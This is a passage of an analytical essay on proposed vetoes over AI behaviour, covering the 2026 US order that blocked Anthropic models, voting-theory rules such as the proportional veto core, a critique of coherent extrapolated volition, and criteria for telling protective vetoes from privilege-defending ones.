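A California law in force since January 2025 clarifies that personal information may include what an AI system can output. But the state's privacy act generally exempts publicly available information, so it gives politicians little control over what a chatbot draws from news reports. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed GDPR changes that would make it easier for developers to train AI on personal data but give people an unconditional right to object. The European Parliament and national governments took up the proposal in 2026. An unconditional right would be simpler to use than delisting, and ordinary people would not have to argue with the company's reviewers. But it would also drop the public-interest test, so a government minister could object as easily as Holmen.

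## Proposed vetoes over AI behavior and who could capture them, 2023 to 2026

An erasure claim covers only what an AI system says about the claimant. The company that trains a shared AI system makes most other decisions about what it says, does or refuses, unless a government intervenes. As of 2026, no affected group appears to hold a binding veto over a widely used model, although researchers have proposed several ways to create one.

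### Who can block a model now

Developers have the most control. They write the documents that guide a model's training, which some call constitutions, and they can change or withdraw the model. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, points out that no formal democratic oversight shaped the constitution for Anthropic's model Claude or the equivalent documents at other companies. He also notes that Facebook, now Meta, once let users vote on some policies, but few did. The company later set up an Oversight Board, but filled it with lawyers, former officials and people from civil society groups.

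The US government showed that it could block AI models too. On 12 June 2026 the Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had just released. Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to Japan Today's *U.S. order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism*. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports, citing a person close to the company, that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks. The order did not cover OpenAI's models, which had shown comparable abilities. Commerce Department agencies had approved Fable for launch only days earlier.

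President Trump had recently signed an executive order that stopped short of letting the government block a release (The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026)). The department used its power over exports instead. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the order in effect created a licensing system without formal tests or agreed thresholds. Two weeks later the administration approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model, and OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request (ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users* (2026)).

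The department cited national security and did not claim to protect a minority, so its order doesn't fit the definition of a captured veto. But without a published test for when the government will act, outsiders can't tell whether it acted on safety grounds or to punish a company that was already suing it. Amazon's role shows that a large company can help trigger a block. There is little reason to think Amazon was trying to hurt a rival. It develops its own AI models, but it had also invested $13 billion in Anthropic, and its chief executive reportedly raised concerns about advanced models in general. The people who lost access, in the United States and abroad, had no formal say in the decision.

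### A veto over the use of research

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that universities and research funders create a protected veto over how AI research is used. They argue that ethics reviews describe risks well but give nobody the authority to stop a harmful use. Under their plan, a committee could halt the transfer or deployment of research if it found one of a few predefined risks, such as military use, surveillance of marginalized groups or a breach of international law. Researchers could appeal, and institutions could not punish people who objected. A university that licensed facial recognition technology, for example, could forbid its use for mass surveillance of ethnic minorities and audit the licensee every year.

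Their best precedent is the institutional review board, a committee that must approve research on human subjects at US institutions with federal funding. The government required these boards after the Tuskegee study, in which its health service left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The boards can stop a study before it starts, on behalf of people with little power over the researchers. But they consider only risks to participants. Sahoo and colleagues also concede that a board may come to serve its institution's interests.

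Sahoo and colleagues want affected communities to have binding authority, not just a chance to comment. Their sample grant condition requires a committee with at least two faculty members, one expert on ethics or policy, and two representatives of communities that the research might affect. The condition doesn't specify how the committee votes or who picks the representatives. If a committee of five decides by majority, the two representatives can't block anything alone. A university could also add faculty members until the representatives had little influence, and it would have a reason to because it earns the licensing fees.

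It is also hard to say which communities count as affected. People who live under an army's drones and people the army defends both have a stake in military AI, and they may want opposite decisions. The scope of the veto is unclear too. Sahoo and colleagues say it should not cover publication, yet their sample condition requires the committee to review research before publication.

Sahoo and colleagues support the plan with a small mathematical model. If six people or institutions share responsibility for a project, and each of the five links between them works 95 percent of the time, then in the model the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is 0.95⁵ ÷ 6, or about 13 percent. A veto raises that share to 100 percent, but only because they assume it does, so the model isn't evidence that a veto would work.

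### A council of citizens

The research veto would do little about the commercial models that most people use, because their developers mostly don't depend on university licenses or research grants. Frazier's proposal would cover those models through a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. The Council would choose three constitutions, and federal agencies would buy only models trained to follow one of them. AI companies, research organizations, and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit constitutions. A company could ignore the Council and give up federal contracts, but Frazier expects that few would, and that many private customers would prefer models that met the same standard.

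The Council would give the public some power to reject a constitution, but it would not give any minority a veto. A group that made up 2 percent of the population would get two of the 100 seats on average, and in a simple random draw it would have about a 13 percent chance of getting none. A company could also follow whichever of the three constitutions it liked best, so a group could stop a model from doing something only if all three forbade it.

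Random selection makes it hard for rich people to buy seats on the Council, but they could more easily influence what it reads and chooses from. Experts from government and industry would prepare the briefing, and AI companies would write some of the constitutions. The first Council could only choose among the submitted constitutions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would assess how models trained on each constitution behave. The center is part of the Department of Commerce, which issued the order against Anthropic.

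### The proportional veto core

Voting theorists have tried to give minorities a veto without specifying in advance which minorities get it. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed the proportional veto core, based on the principle that a group with a given share of the voters should be able to rule out nearly the same share of the options if its members agree on which are worst. The core contains every option that no group can block. Micha and Kizilkaya (2026), in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, note that Moulin proved it is never empty.

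Recent papers apply this principle to AI. The Habermas machine, a tool from Google DeepMind, drafts statements that all members of a group might accept and picks one with a voting method based on majority comparisons. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes choosing from the proportional veto core instead, so that minorities can avoid the statements they most disagree with.

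Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask which options a society should consent to, such as which responses an AI system may give. Each person ranks the options and also marks the ones he or she approves. Out of n people, a group S with |S| members blocks an option if it meets two conditions:

- No member of the group approves the option.
- The share of all options that every member ranks above it is greater than 1 − |S|/n.

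Suppose ten people judge ten possible AI responses, and three of them agree on which are worst and approve none of those. For these three, 1 − |S|/n is 0.7, so they can block a response if they all rank more than seven of the ten above it. They rank nine responses above the worst and eight above the second worst, so they can block both, but they can't block the third worst because they rank only seven above it. The other seven people can't overturn either block, however much they like the responses.

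The share has to be greater than 1 − |S|/n because, if equality were enough, ten people with ten different least favorites could each block one response and leave none.

### Size and cohesion

The definition has no term for wealth, office or vulnerability. This implies that a group's power depends only on its size and on how far its members agree, though that is an inference from the definition and not a finding by Dong and colleagues. A privileged 30 percent that agrees on what it dislikes gets the same veto as a vulnerable 30 percent. A vulnerable 2 percent can't block any of the ten responses, even one that all its members consider dangerous, because they would have to rank more than 98 percent of the options above that response.

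The rule has an advantage over most of the historical vetoes because it gives a very small elite very little power. If the imaginary island had 100 options, the 40 landowners (4 percent of the population) could block three, and the 100 tenants who speak their own language (10 percent) could block nine. The British peers and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would have had almost no veto under such a rule, but a larger privileged group, such as white South Africans in 1991, would have had a substantial one.

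The strength of a veto also depends on the list of options. A group of 2 percent needs a list of at least 51 options before it can block even one. Near-copies can also weaken a veto. Suppose three of the ten responses are versions of the same insult, and the three people it targets rank all of them at the bottom. If they agree on the order, they can block two versions but not the third. If they each rank a different version last, they may be unable to block any. Whoever writes the list, which for an AI system would usually be the developer, can therefore weaken a veto without breaking the rule. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* offers a partial remedy by measuring a group's share against a very large set of possible statements. That helps small groups, but a group of 2 percent still can't block everything it fears if harmful statements make up 5 percent of the set.

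### Adding a test of support

The proportional rule can also let through an option that hardly anyone approves, because the people who dislike it may have little else in common. Dong and colleagues set out to fix this with an approval-weighted version, which divides the size of the blocking group by the number of people who approve the option instead of the total number of voters. This makes an unpopular option easier to block, and any option that survives has the approval of at least half the voters.

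If everyone outside a group of s people approves an option, the group's veto covers a share of s/(n − s) instead of s/n. With 100 voters and ten options, and with a group whose members all have the same ranking and approve none of the options at issue, the results are:

| Size of the group | Options it can block, proportional rule | Options it can block, approval-weighted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
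| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 30 | 2 | 4 |
| 40 | 3 | 6 |

The change makes large minorities much stronger but doesn't help a group of two. It is no better than the original rule at distinguishing the privileged from the vulnerable.

Dong and colleagues tested these rules on five sets of data. They counted how often a simpler rule, which keeps every option that at least half the voters approve, let through an option that some group could have blocked under the proportional rule:

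| What people judged | Number of votes held | Votes where the majority rule kept a blockable option |
|---|---|---|
| Four AI responses to an ethical question | 319 | 50 |
| Computer-generated choices among five options | 600 | 115 |
| Candidates in real elections | 9 | 0 |
| 100 possible recipients of a kidney | 60 | 37 |
| 100 policies for self-driving cars | 60 | 0 |

The proportional rule did badly on support, keeping an option that most people had not approved in 52 of the 319 votes on AI responses, all nine elections, and every vote on kidneys and cars. The approval-weighted rule had no failures of either kind, but Dong and colleagues had already proved that it couldn't. The test was still useful because it showed that the other rules fail on real opinions as well as in invented examples.

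These results show little about small minorities, because with only four AI responses to choose from, a group needs more than a quarter of the voters to block one under the proportional rule. In the kidney data, the voters were 301 survey respondents and the options were patients, so the veto belonged to the respondents rather than to the patients, who had the most at stake. Dong and colleagues also assume that everyone votes honestly, but a group that wanted more influence could claim to disapprove of options it would accept.

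In 175 of the 319 votes on AI responses, at least one of the four responses had everyone's approval. A developer that needs only one acceptable response could use such a response without overruling anybody, and no veto would then be needed.

### What protection costs, and who sets the weights

Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-ApprovalVeto*, measure how much everyone else may lose when minorities get more protection. Each voter has k votes for options and k votes against. They place voters and options on an imaginary map, where people prefer whatever is closer, and add up the voters' distances from the winner. With ten options and k = 1, the total is never more than three times the minimum, but a group with 30% of the voters has no guaranteed veto. With k = 10, the group can rule out the two options it agrees are worst, but the total can be up to 19 times the minimum. These are worst cases,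 and the loss in ordinary votes may be much smaller.

An AI system that ranks options, such as a search tool, has to place every option somewhere, so a group can push an option down the list but not remove it. Micha and Kizilkaya extend the proportional veto to rankings, with protection that weakens at lower positions. Under the simpler of their two rules, three people in ten could keep the result they consider worst of ten out of the top seven places and the next worst out of the top four. This resembles delisting, except that a group would need enough members who agree and would not have to give a reason.

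The mathematics would also allow a veto that favored the vulnerable. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi 2026) uses a general version in which voters can have different weights, and some option always survives whatever the weights are. A group with 2 percent of the voters and 30 percent of the total weight could block the two worst of ten options, and each member would count 15 times as much as the average voter. Rossi's main results use equal weights. Someone would have to decide which groups are vulnerable, because the formula does not determine who should get more weight. A company could use the same method to give extra weight to its largest customers.

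### Bargaining with a random dictator

A group can also gain power from what happens if nobody agrees. In 2023, Thomas Cederborg raised this problem about a version of coherent extrapolated volition, a design for an AI far more powerful than any that exists. The idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do roughly what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it did and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things.

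People might still disagree, so one version adds an imaginary parliament. The AI models a delegate for each person, and the delegates negotiate over what the AI should do. They bargain as if one of them, picked at random, would become dictator if they failed to agree. This seems fair because everyone has the same chance, but Cederborg objected that this setup gives the most bargaining power to the people who most want to hurt others.

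Yudkowsky accepted the objection and illustrated it with numbers. Suppose that 1 percent of people sincerely want to harm everyone else, and that the harm would be 100 times as bad as a good outcome would be good. If a good outcome is worth 1 to an ordinary person and getting nothing is worth 0, the random draw is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

That is slightly worse than nothing, so the other 99 percent would do better to let the 1 percent use all the world's resources as they liked, in exchange for a promise not to hurt anyone. The result is even worse in Cederborg's own example, where religious fanatics want the AI to punish all heretics as severely as possible. The heretics' delegates agree to a guaranteed but milder punishment to avoid a small chance of the worst one.

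Some readers replied that such fanatics are rare, so their votes would count for little, and that most of them would change their minds if they thought more clearly. Cederborg answered that the design rewards the wish to do harm in any population, and rewards it more the greater the harm, so a smaller group can make up for its numbers by wanting something worse. If only one person in 1,000 wanted to do harm, but the harm were 1,000 times as bad as a good outcome is good, the draw would again be worth slightly less than nothing. Cederborg expects that a very capable AI could devise harms on that scale.

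The reply about rarity works better if the design limits how bad any outcome can be rated. With a limit of 100, one person in 1,000 would reduce the value of the draw only to about 0.9. But such people could still demand about a tenth of everything, which is 100 times their share of the population. Dropping the random draw, as Cederborg points out, would let a solid majority do whatever it liked to everyone else.

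Cederborg thinks leaving out the fanatics would not solve the underlying problem. He imagines Steve, an ordinary person among the billions whose wishes the AI combines. Steve has no real influence over which of their wishes about him the AI adopts. Cederborg suggests that the AI should count a wish about Steve only if the wish shows concern for his well-being or Steve would approve of counting it, and that everyone should have the same protection.

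This would give each person a veto over only those wishes that are about them. Because the veto wouldn't depend on group size, it would protect a vulnerable 2 percent as fully as a privileged 30 percent. But privileged people could capture it by interpreting "about" broadly. A landowner could claim that other people's wish to tax his land is a wish about him, and a politician could claim the same of voters' wish to read about his record.

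## Criteria for telling protective vetoes over AI behavior from privilege-defending ones

A fair rule for vetoes over AI behavior can't just take people's word for what concerns them. The 2025 article *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* sets out a test for vetoes in ethnically divided societies, and much of it also makes sense for AI.

### Reasons that others can accept

The article accepts that each community can judge its own vital interests, since a community usually knows best what matters to it, but denies that this judgment settles when it may use its veto. A veto blocks a decision for everybody, including people outside the community who wanted it, and a democracy owes them equal concern. A vital interest is therefore necessary to justify a veto but not sufficient.

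The community must also meet a standard of public reason, an idea the article takes from John Rawls. It has to give reasons that others can accept as free and equal citizens, such as equality or the rule of law, and not reasons that depend on a religion they don't share. If it can't, it should not use the veto, and the majority decides. The reasons must be ones that people committed to fairness ought to accept, even if they don't. Otherwise a majority could defeat any veto by refusing to be persuaded.

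People disagree about what equality requires, so the article uses human rights law to make the test more specific. Suppose a legislature wants to let local councils decide who gets public housing, and one community tries to veto the bill because of past discrimination. A UN treaty protects the right to adequate housing, and the committee that interprets it has explained what this means for affordability and security of tenure, but not which level of government should allocate the houses. The article concludes that the community can't veto the bill on these grounds, though the councils could violate human rights law if they later discriminated.

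That result would be hard to accept in Northern Ireland. In the 1960s, some unionist councils there favored Protestants when allocating houses. This discrimination helped start the civil rights movement, and in 1971 a central body took over public housing. A community with that history has good evidence of what councils might do, but by the time it could prove new discrimination, other people would be living in the houses. The test would protect it better if the judge also considered the councils' record.

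The article opposes letting communities judge their own vetoes. Courts could judge them instead. In the upper house of Bosnia's parliament, a dispute over a "vital national interest" veto can go to the Constitutional Court, and parties use this veto far less than the entity vote in the lower house. But Bosnian Serb politicians have challenged the court's legitimacy and obstructed the appointment of judges. The article therefore tends to favor equality and human rights commissions, which normally give advice rather than binding orders. But politicians can ignore advice. In Northern Ireland's Assembly, the Human Rights Commission's advice on the age of criminal responsibility persuaded no unionists.

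In *Vetoes, deadlock and deliberative umpiring*, Levy and O'Flynn (2025) propose that the judge use the proportionality test from constitutional law. The judge would ask whether a measure has a legitimate aim, whether it would serve that aim, whether something milder would work as well, and whether its benefits justify its burdens. Both the side that proposes a law and the side that vetoes it would have to answer these questions. Canada's Supreme Court used this kind of test in 1988. It accepted that Quebec had good reason to protect French and that a law on commercial signs could help, but it rejected a ban on other languages because Quebec didn't need to go that far.

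### Six questions

Privileged people can often give reasons that others accept. Lord Lansdowne argued that voters should have a say before a great change, and the National Party argued that no group should dominate another. Both had a lot of property to protect. So it also matters who holds a veto and what they gain from it.

The following six questions are a synthesis of the historical cases and the theory, and none of the works discussed so far proposes them as a set:

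1. Does the veto stop a harm to its holder or a remedy owed to others? Tenants who block the closing of their school prevent a harm to themselves. The senators who filibustered anti-lynching bills denied other people protection from murder.
2. Can the holder protect itself by other means, such as money, office, votes or the courts?
3. Does the holder gain from what happens when it blocks a proposal? If so, it can reject every compromise and wait.
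4. Does the rule limit the veto's scope and require reasons? Limits make misuse harder, and reasons give other people something to check.
5. Can those who bear the cost contest or end the veto? If they can, a mistake does less damage.
6. Did the rule count those people as a group at all? A rule can balance several interests carefully and still leave out the people with the most to lose.

In the table, "others" are the people who bear the cost of the veto:

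| Veto | Harm to holder or remedy for others? | Other protection? | Gain from blocking? | Limits and reasons? | Can others end it? | Were others a recognized group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun's concurrent majority | Both: tariffs and slavery | Yes: wealth and office | Yes: slavery continues | No | No | No: enslaved people had no veto |
| House of Lords, 1909 budget | Both: land taxes and money for pensions | Yes | Yes: lower taxes | Only by custom | Yes: by election, then by law | Partly: women and many men couldn't vote |
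| Filibusters of civil rights bills | Remedy | Yes: state governments | Yes: white rule continues | No | Barely: most Black southerners couldn't vote | No |
| Filibuster of the SAVE America Act, 2026 | Harm, but to voters, not senators | Senators yes, many voters no | Perhaps, in elections | No | Yes: 51 senators could change the rule | Yes, as voters |
| UN veto on Syria, 2014 | Remedy | Yes | Yes: protects an ally | Few limits, no reasons | No | No: only governments vote |
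| South Africa's 1991 plan | Both: safety, but also land and schools | Yes: wealth | Yes: keeps old privileges | No: covered every law | No | Yes, as voters |
| Northern Ireland's petition on marriage, November 2015 | Remedy | Yes: led the government | Kept a law it favored | No | Not in the Assembly | No: only as unionists or nationalists |
| Belgium's alarm bell | Harm | Partly: half the cabinet | Little: the government may fall | Yes | Partly: it only delays a bill | Mostly: German speakers aren't a separate group |
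| Delisting | Usually harm | Often no, but politicians yes | Yes: fewer people find the page | Yes | Rarely: readers can't see what is missing | Partly: nobody speaks for the public |

The questions came from these cases, so their fit with the table doesn't prove that they would work for other cases. Even for these cases, several answers are unclear or conflict.

The question about harm depends on what people already consider fair. A land tax harms a landowner, but the money may pay for a pension that an old laborer deserves. It helps to ask how the veto holder would fare if the measure passed. Lansdowne would still have been rich, while the tenants on the island would have lost their only school. The answer is easier for marriage, because unionist couples would have kept every right they had.

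A veto holder's gain from a block is suspicious when the holder has other protection and the people on the other side would be seriously harmed by waiting. The gain alone proves little, because anyone with a useful veto gains from it, including the tenants who keep their school open.

The House of Lords veto does badly on most of the questions, but others could end it, since the peers gave way after an election. That limited the damage, though it didn't make the veto fair. South Africa's plan does well on recognition because everyone would have had a vote, but it would still have let a wealthy minority block most reforms. Delisting has sensible limits, but hardly anyone can contest a wrong decision to remove a link.

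The questions work for vetoes whose holders are also the people they protect, but the 2026 filibuster was different. The senators who held the veto had plenty of power, while the citizens who might have lost their registration did not. When someone holds a veto on another group's behalf, the question about other protection should be asked about that group, and the question about gain should be asked about both the group and the holder.

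A veto that denies others a remedy and belongs to people who can already protect themselves is probably defending privilege, however carefully its rules limit it, so adding up the answers would be a mistake. Good limits and a right to contest the veto matter most when the answers about harm and protection are uncertain.

### What happens after a block

When a legislature rejects a bill, the old law usually stays in force, and anyone can read it. Blocking a change to an AI system may not have such a clear result. Suppose a chatbot gives a short account of a civil war, the developer proposes a longer one, and a community that fought in the war vetoes it. There are at least three possible defaults:

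- The chatbot refuses to discuss the war.
- It keeps giving the short account.
- The developer writes another account.

Each default gives power to different people, so whoever sets the default has some of the veto's power. If the default is refusal, a group that wants silence only has to veto every draft. Two communities could veto each other's accounts and leave users with nothing, though neither wanted that. If the old account stays, the side it favors can block every correction. If the developer decides, it benefits from deadlock and has less reason to look for an account both communities can accept.

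Keeping the old behavior may also be impossible. Developers replace their models, and a new model may answer differently even where nobody proposed a change. A chatbot also has no old answer to keep when users ask about a war that began last week.

Developers currently set nearly all of these defaults. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, argue that consultation gives people no secure influence as long as developers choose whom to consult and which suggestions to use. They compare this to life under a benevolent dictator, who treats people well but could stop at any time. They propose that the law require an independent party in the design process to suggest whom to include and check that developers consider what those people say. Developers would have to show how they used the advice, and participants could contest it. The same requirements could be extended to defaults,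 so that developers alone wouldn't decide what happens after a successful veto.

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, give an example of a blocking power that failed partly because its holders didn't justify using it. OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to put the public interest ahead of profit, removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. It gave no clear and persuasive reasons, so the decision looked arbitrary to outsiders. Investors and staff pressed for his return, and the board gave way within days. Investors and staff had a lot of power, so better reasons might not have saved the decision, but they would have let people judge whether the board was acting in the public interest.

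A fairer system would set and publish the default before anyone knew who would use the veto. It would also treat a refusal as a choice that needs reasons, because getting no answer may harm a person as much as getting a bad one. A time limit and a way to break deadlocks may matter more than the voting threshold, as they did in South Africa's constitutional talks.

### Four invented requests

Suppose an independent body can block some of what a widely used chatbot says, and four groups apply to it.

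A disabled people's organization asks the body to block jokes and stories that present disabled people as burdens who would be better off dead. Such material harms the people the organization represents, and those who need the chatbot for school or work can't easily avoid it. Blocking it wouldn't deny anyone else a remedy. But a ban on everything demeaning could stop a historian from quoting Nazi propaganda or a disabled comedian from working on an act. If the default is refusal, the chatbot may also stop answering ordinary questions about wheelchairs or seizures, which would hurt the people the veto is meant to protect. The body should grant a narrower block that allows history, quotation and ordinary advice, and disabled users who disagree with the organization should be able to appeal.

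A mayor asks the body to stop the chatbot from mentioning an accurate audit that found she had steered city contracts to her donors. She says the reports have led to threats against her family. The threats justify keeping her home address out of the answers, but they don't justify hiding the audit, which voters need to judge her. She can reply through her press office and ask the developer to correct mistakes, but voters can't contest the removal of something they have never heard of. The body should refuse, even if the mayor belongs to a persecuted minority, because the request concerns her power over voters. If the audit story were false, like ChatGPT's claim that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had murdered his children, she should get a correction.

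Twelve companies that make a cheap electric heater ask the body to block warnings about a fire risk until regulators finish an investigation. They argue that they are a tiny minority and a false warning could ruin them. Other people could accept that reason, since nobody benefits from false warnings, so the request might pass a simple test of public reason. But the companies earn money from every month of silence, and they can publish their own safety tests or sue over false statements. A family with the heater in a child's bedroom may not know to ask about the risk. The body should refuse but require the chatbot to explain that the investigation isn't finished. However, Cohen and Suzor cite research finding that technology companies pay more attention to groups that bring in a lot of revenue, so an industry that buys many AI services might get its way without a formal veto.

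The hardest request comes from a religious community of 5,000 people that has suffered violent attacks. Its leaders want the chatbot to stop telling members how other scholars interpret their scriptures and where people who leave can find housing. The community is vulnerable in the wider society and could disappear if its young people left. But the veto would deny the community's own dissenters information they want, and these dissenters may depend on the leaders for their jobs, homes and marriages. The leaders still count them among the 5,000 when they ask the body for protection.

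The body should refuse this request too, because the relationship that matters is between the leaders and the dissenters. It could still require the chatbot to describe the community's beliefs accurately and not to urge members to leave when they ask about something else. This won't satisfy leaders who believe that leaving endangers a person's soul. The body can explain that it decided to protect each member's freedom, but it can't prove to those leaders that freedom matters more.

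### Three objections

One objection is that a majority may judge vulnerability badly. The people who decide which groups need protection will often belong to groups that don't need it, and international law has no agreed definition of a minority. Cohen and Suzor warn that a majority that values freedom from harassment can still overlook a threat to it that mainly affects a marginalized group.

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young tried to make such judgments more systematic. She wanted oppressed groups to have a veto over policies that affect them directly, such as land use on Indian reservations. Oxford University Press' *Key Thinker* lists the five forms of oppression she identified: exploitation, marginalization, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence. These are useful because they include harms that income figures miss. But *Young, Gilbert, and Social Groups*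 argues that her way of defining groups produces arbitrary and inconsistent categories. Her approach could also cover women, old people, the working class and racial minorities, who together make up most of the population.

Judging each request separately requires no complete list of vulnerable groups, and a wrong decision about one request does less damage than leaving a group off a list. But an official who can't see that a group is vulnerable may also miss the harm it describes, so the judging body should include people from outside the majority, give its reasons and hear appeals.

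Vulnerability also changes. Britain defeated the Afrikaners' republics in 1902, and many Afrikaners were still poor in the 1930s, but in 1948 their National Party took power and began to build apartheid. A permanent veto granted because of their defeat would have lasted longer than the reason for it. A veto over AI behavior should therefore expire unless the judging body renews it. A hostile majority could wait for the date and refuse renewal, so the body should have to show that the holder's position has improved before it ends the protection. The date shouldn't depend on the release of a new model, because the developer could then choose when the veto ended.

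The strongest objection is that enforceable rights may protect minorities better than vetoes do. A right against discrimination belongs to every person, so a gay unionist or a religious dissenter doesn't need a group's permission to use it. A court can also order a change, which a veto can't do. The power to block changes wouldn't help a blind person whose screen reader doesn't work with a chatbot. Nor would it have helped gay couples in Northern Ireland, who needed a right to marry.

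Rights should usually come first for that reason, but they don't cover everything. Cohen and Suzor point out that courts need legal limits to enforce, and that a new kind of harm may not fit any existing claim. People who sue may also have to prove who caused the harm and what each of them lost. That is difficult when a chatbot makes slightly demeaning remarks to millions of people, none of whom loses enough to justify hiring a lawyer. A temporary veto could help in such cases. Like Belgium's alarm bell, it could suspend a planned change to the system's behavior for 30 days while an independent body examined it.
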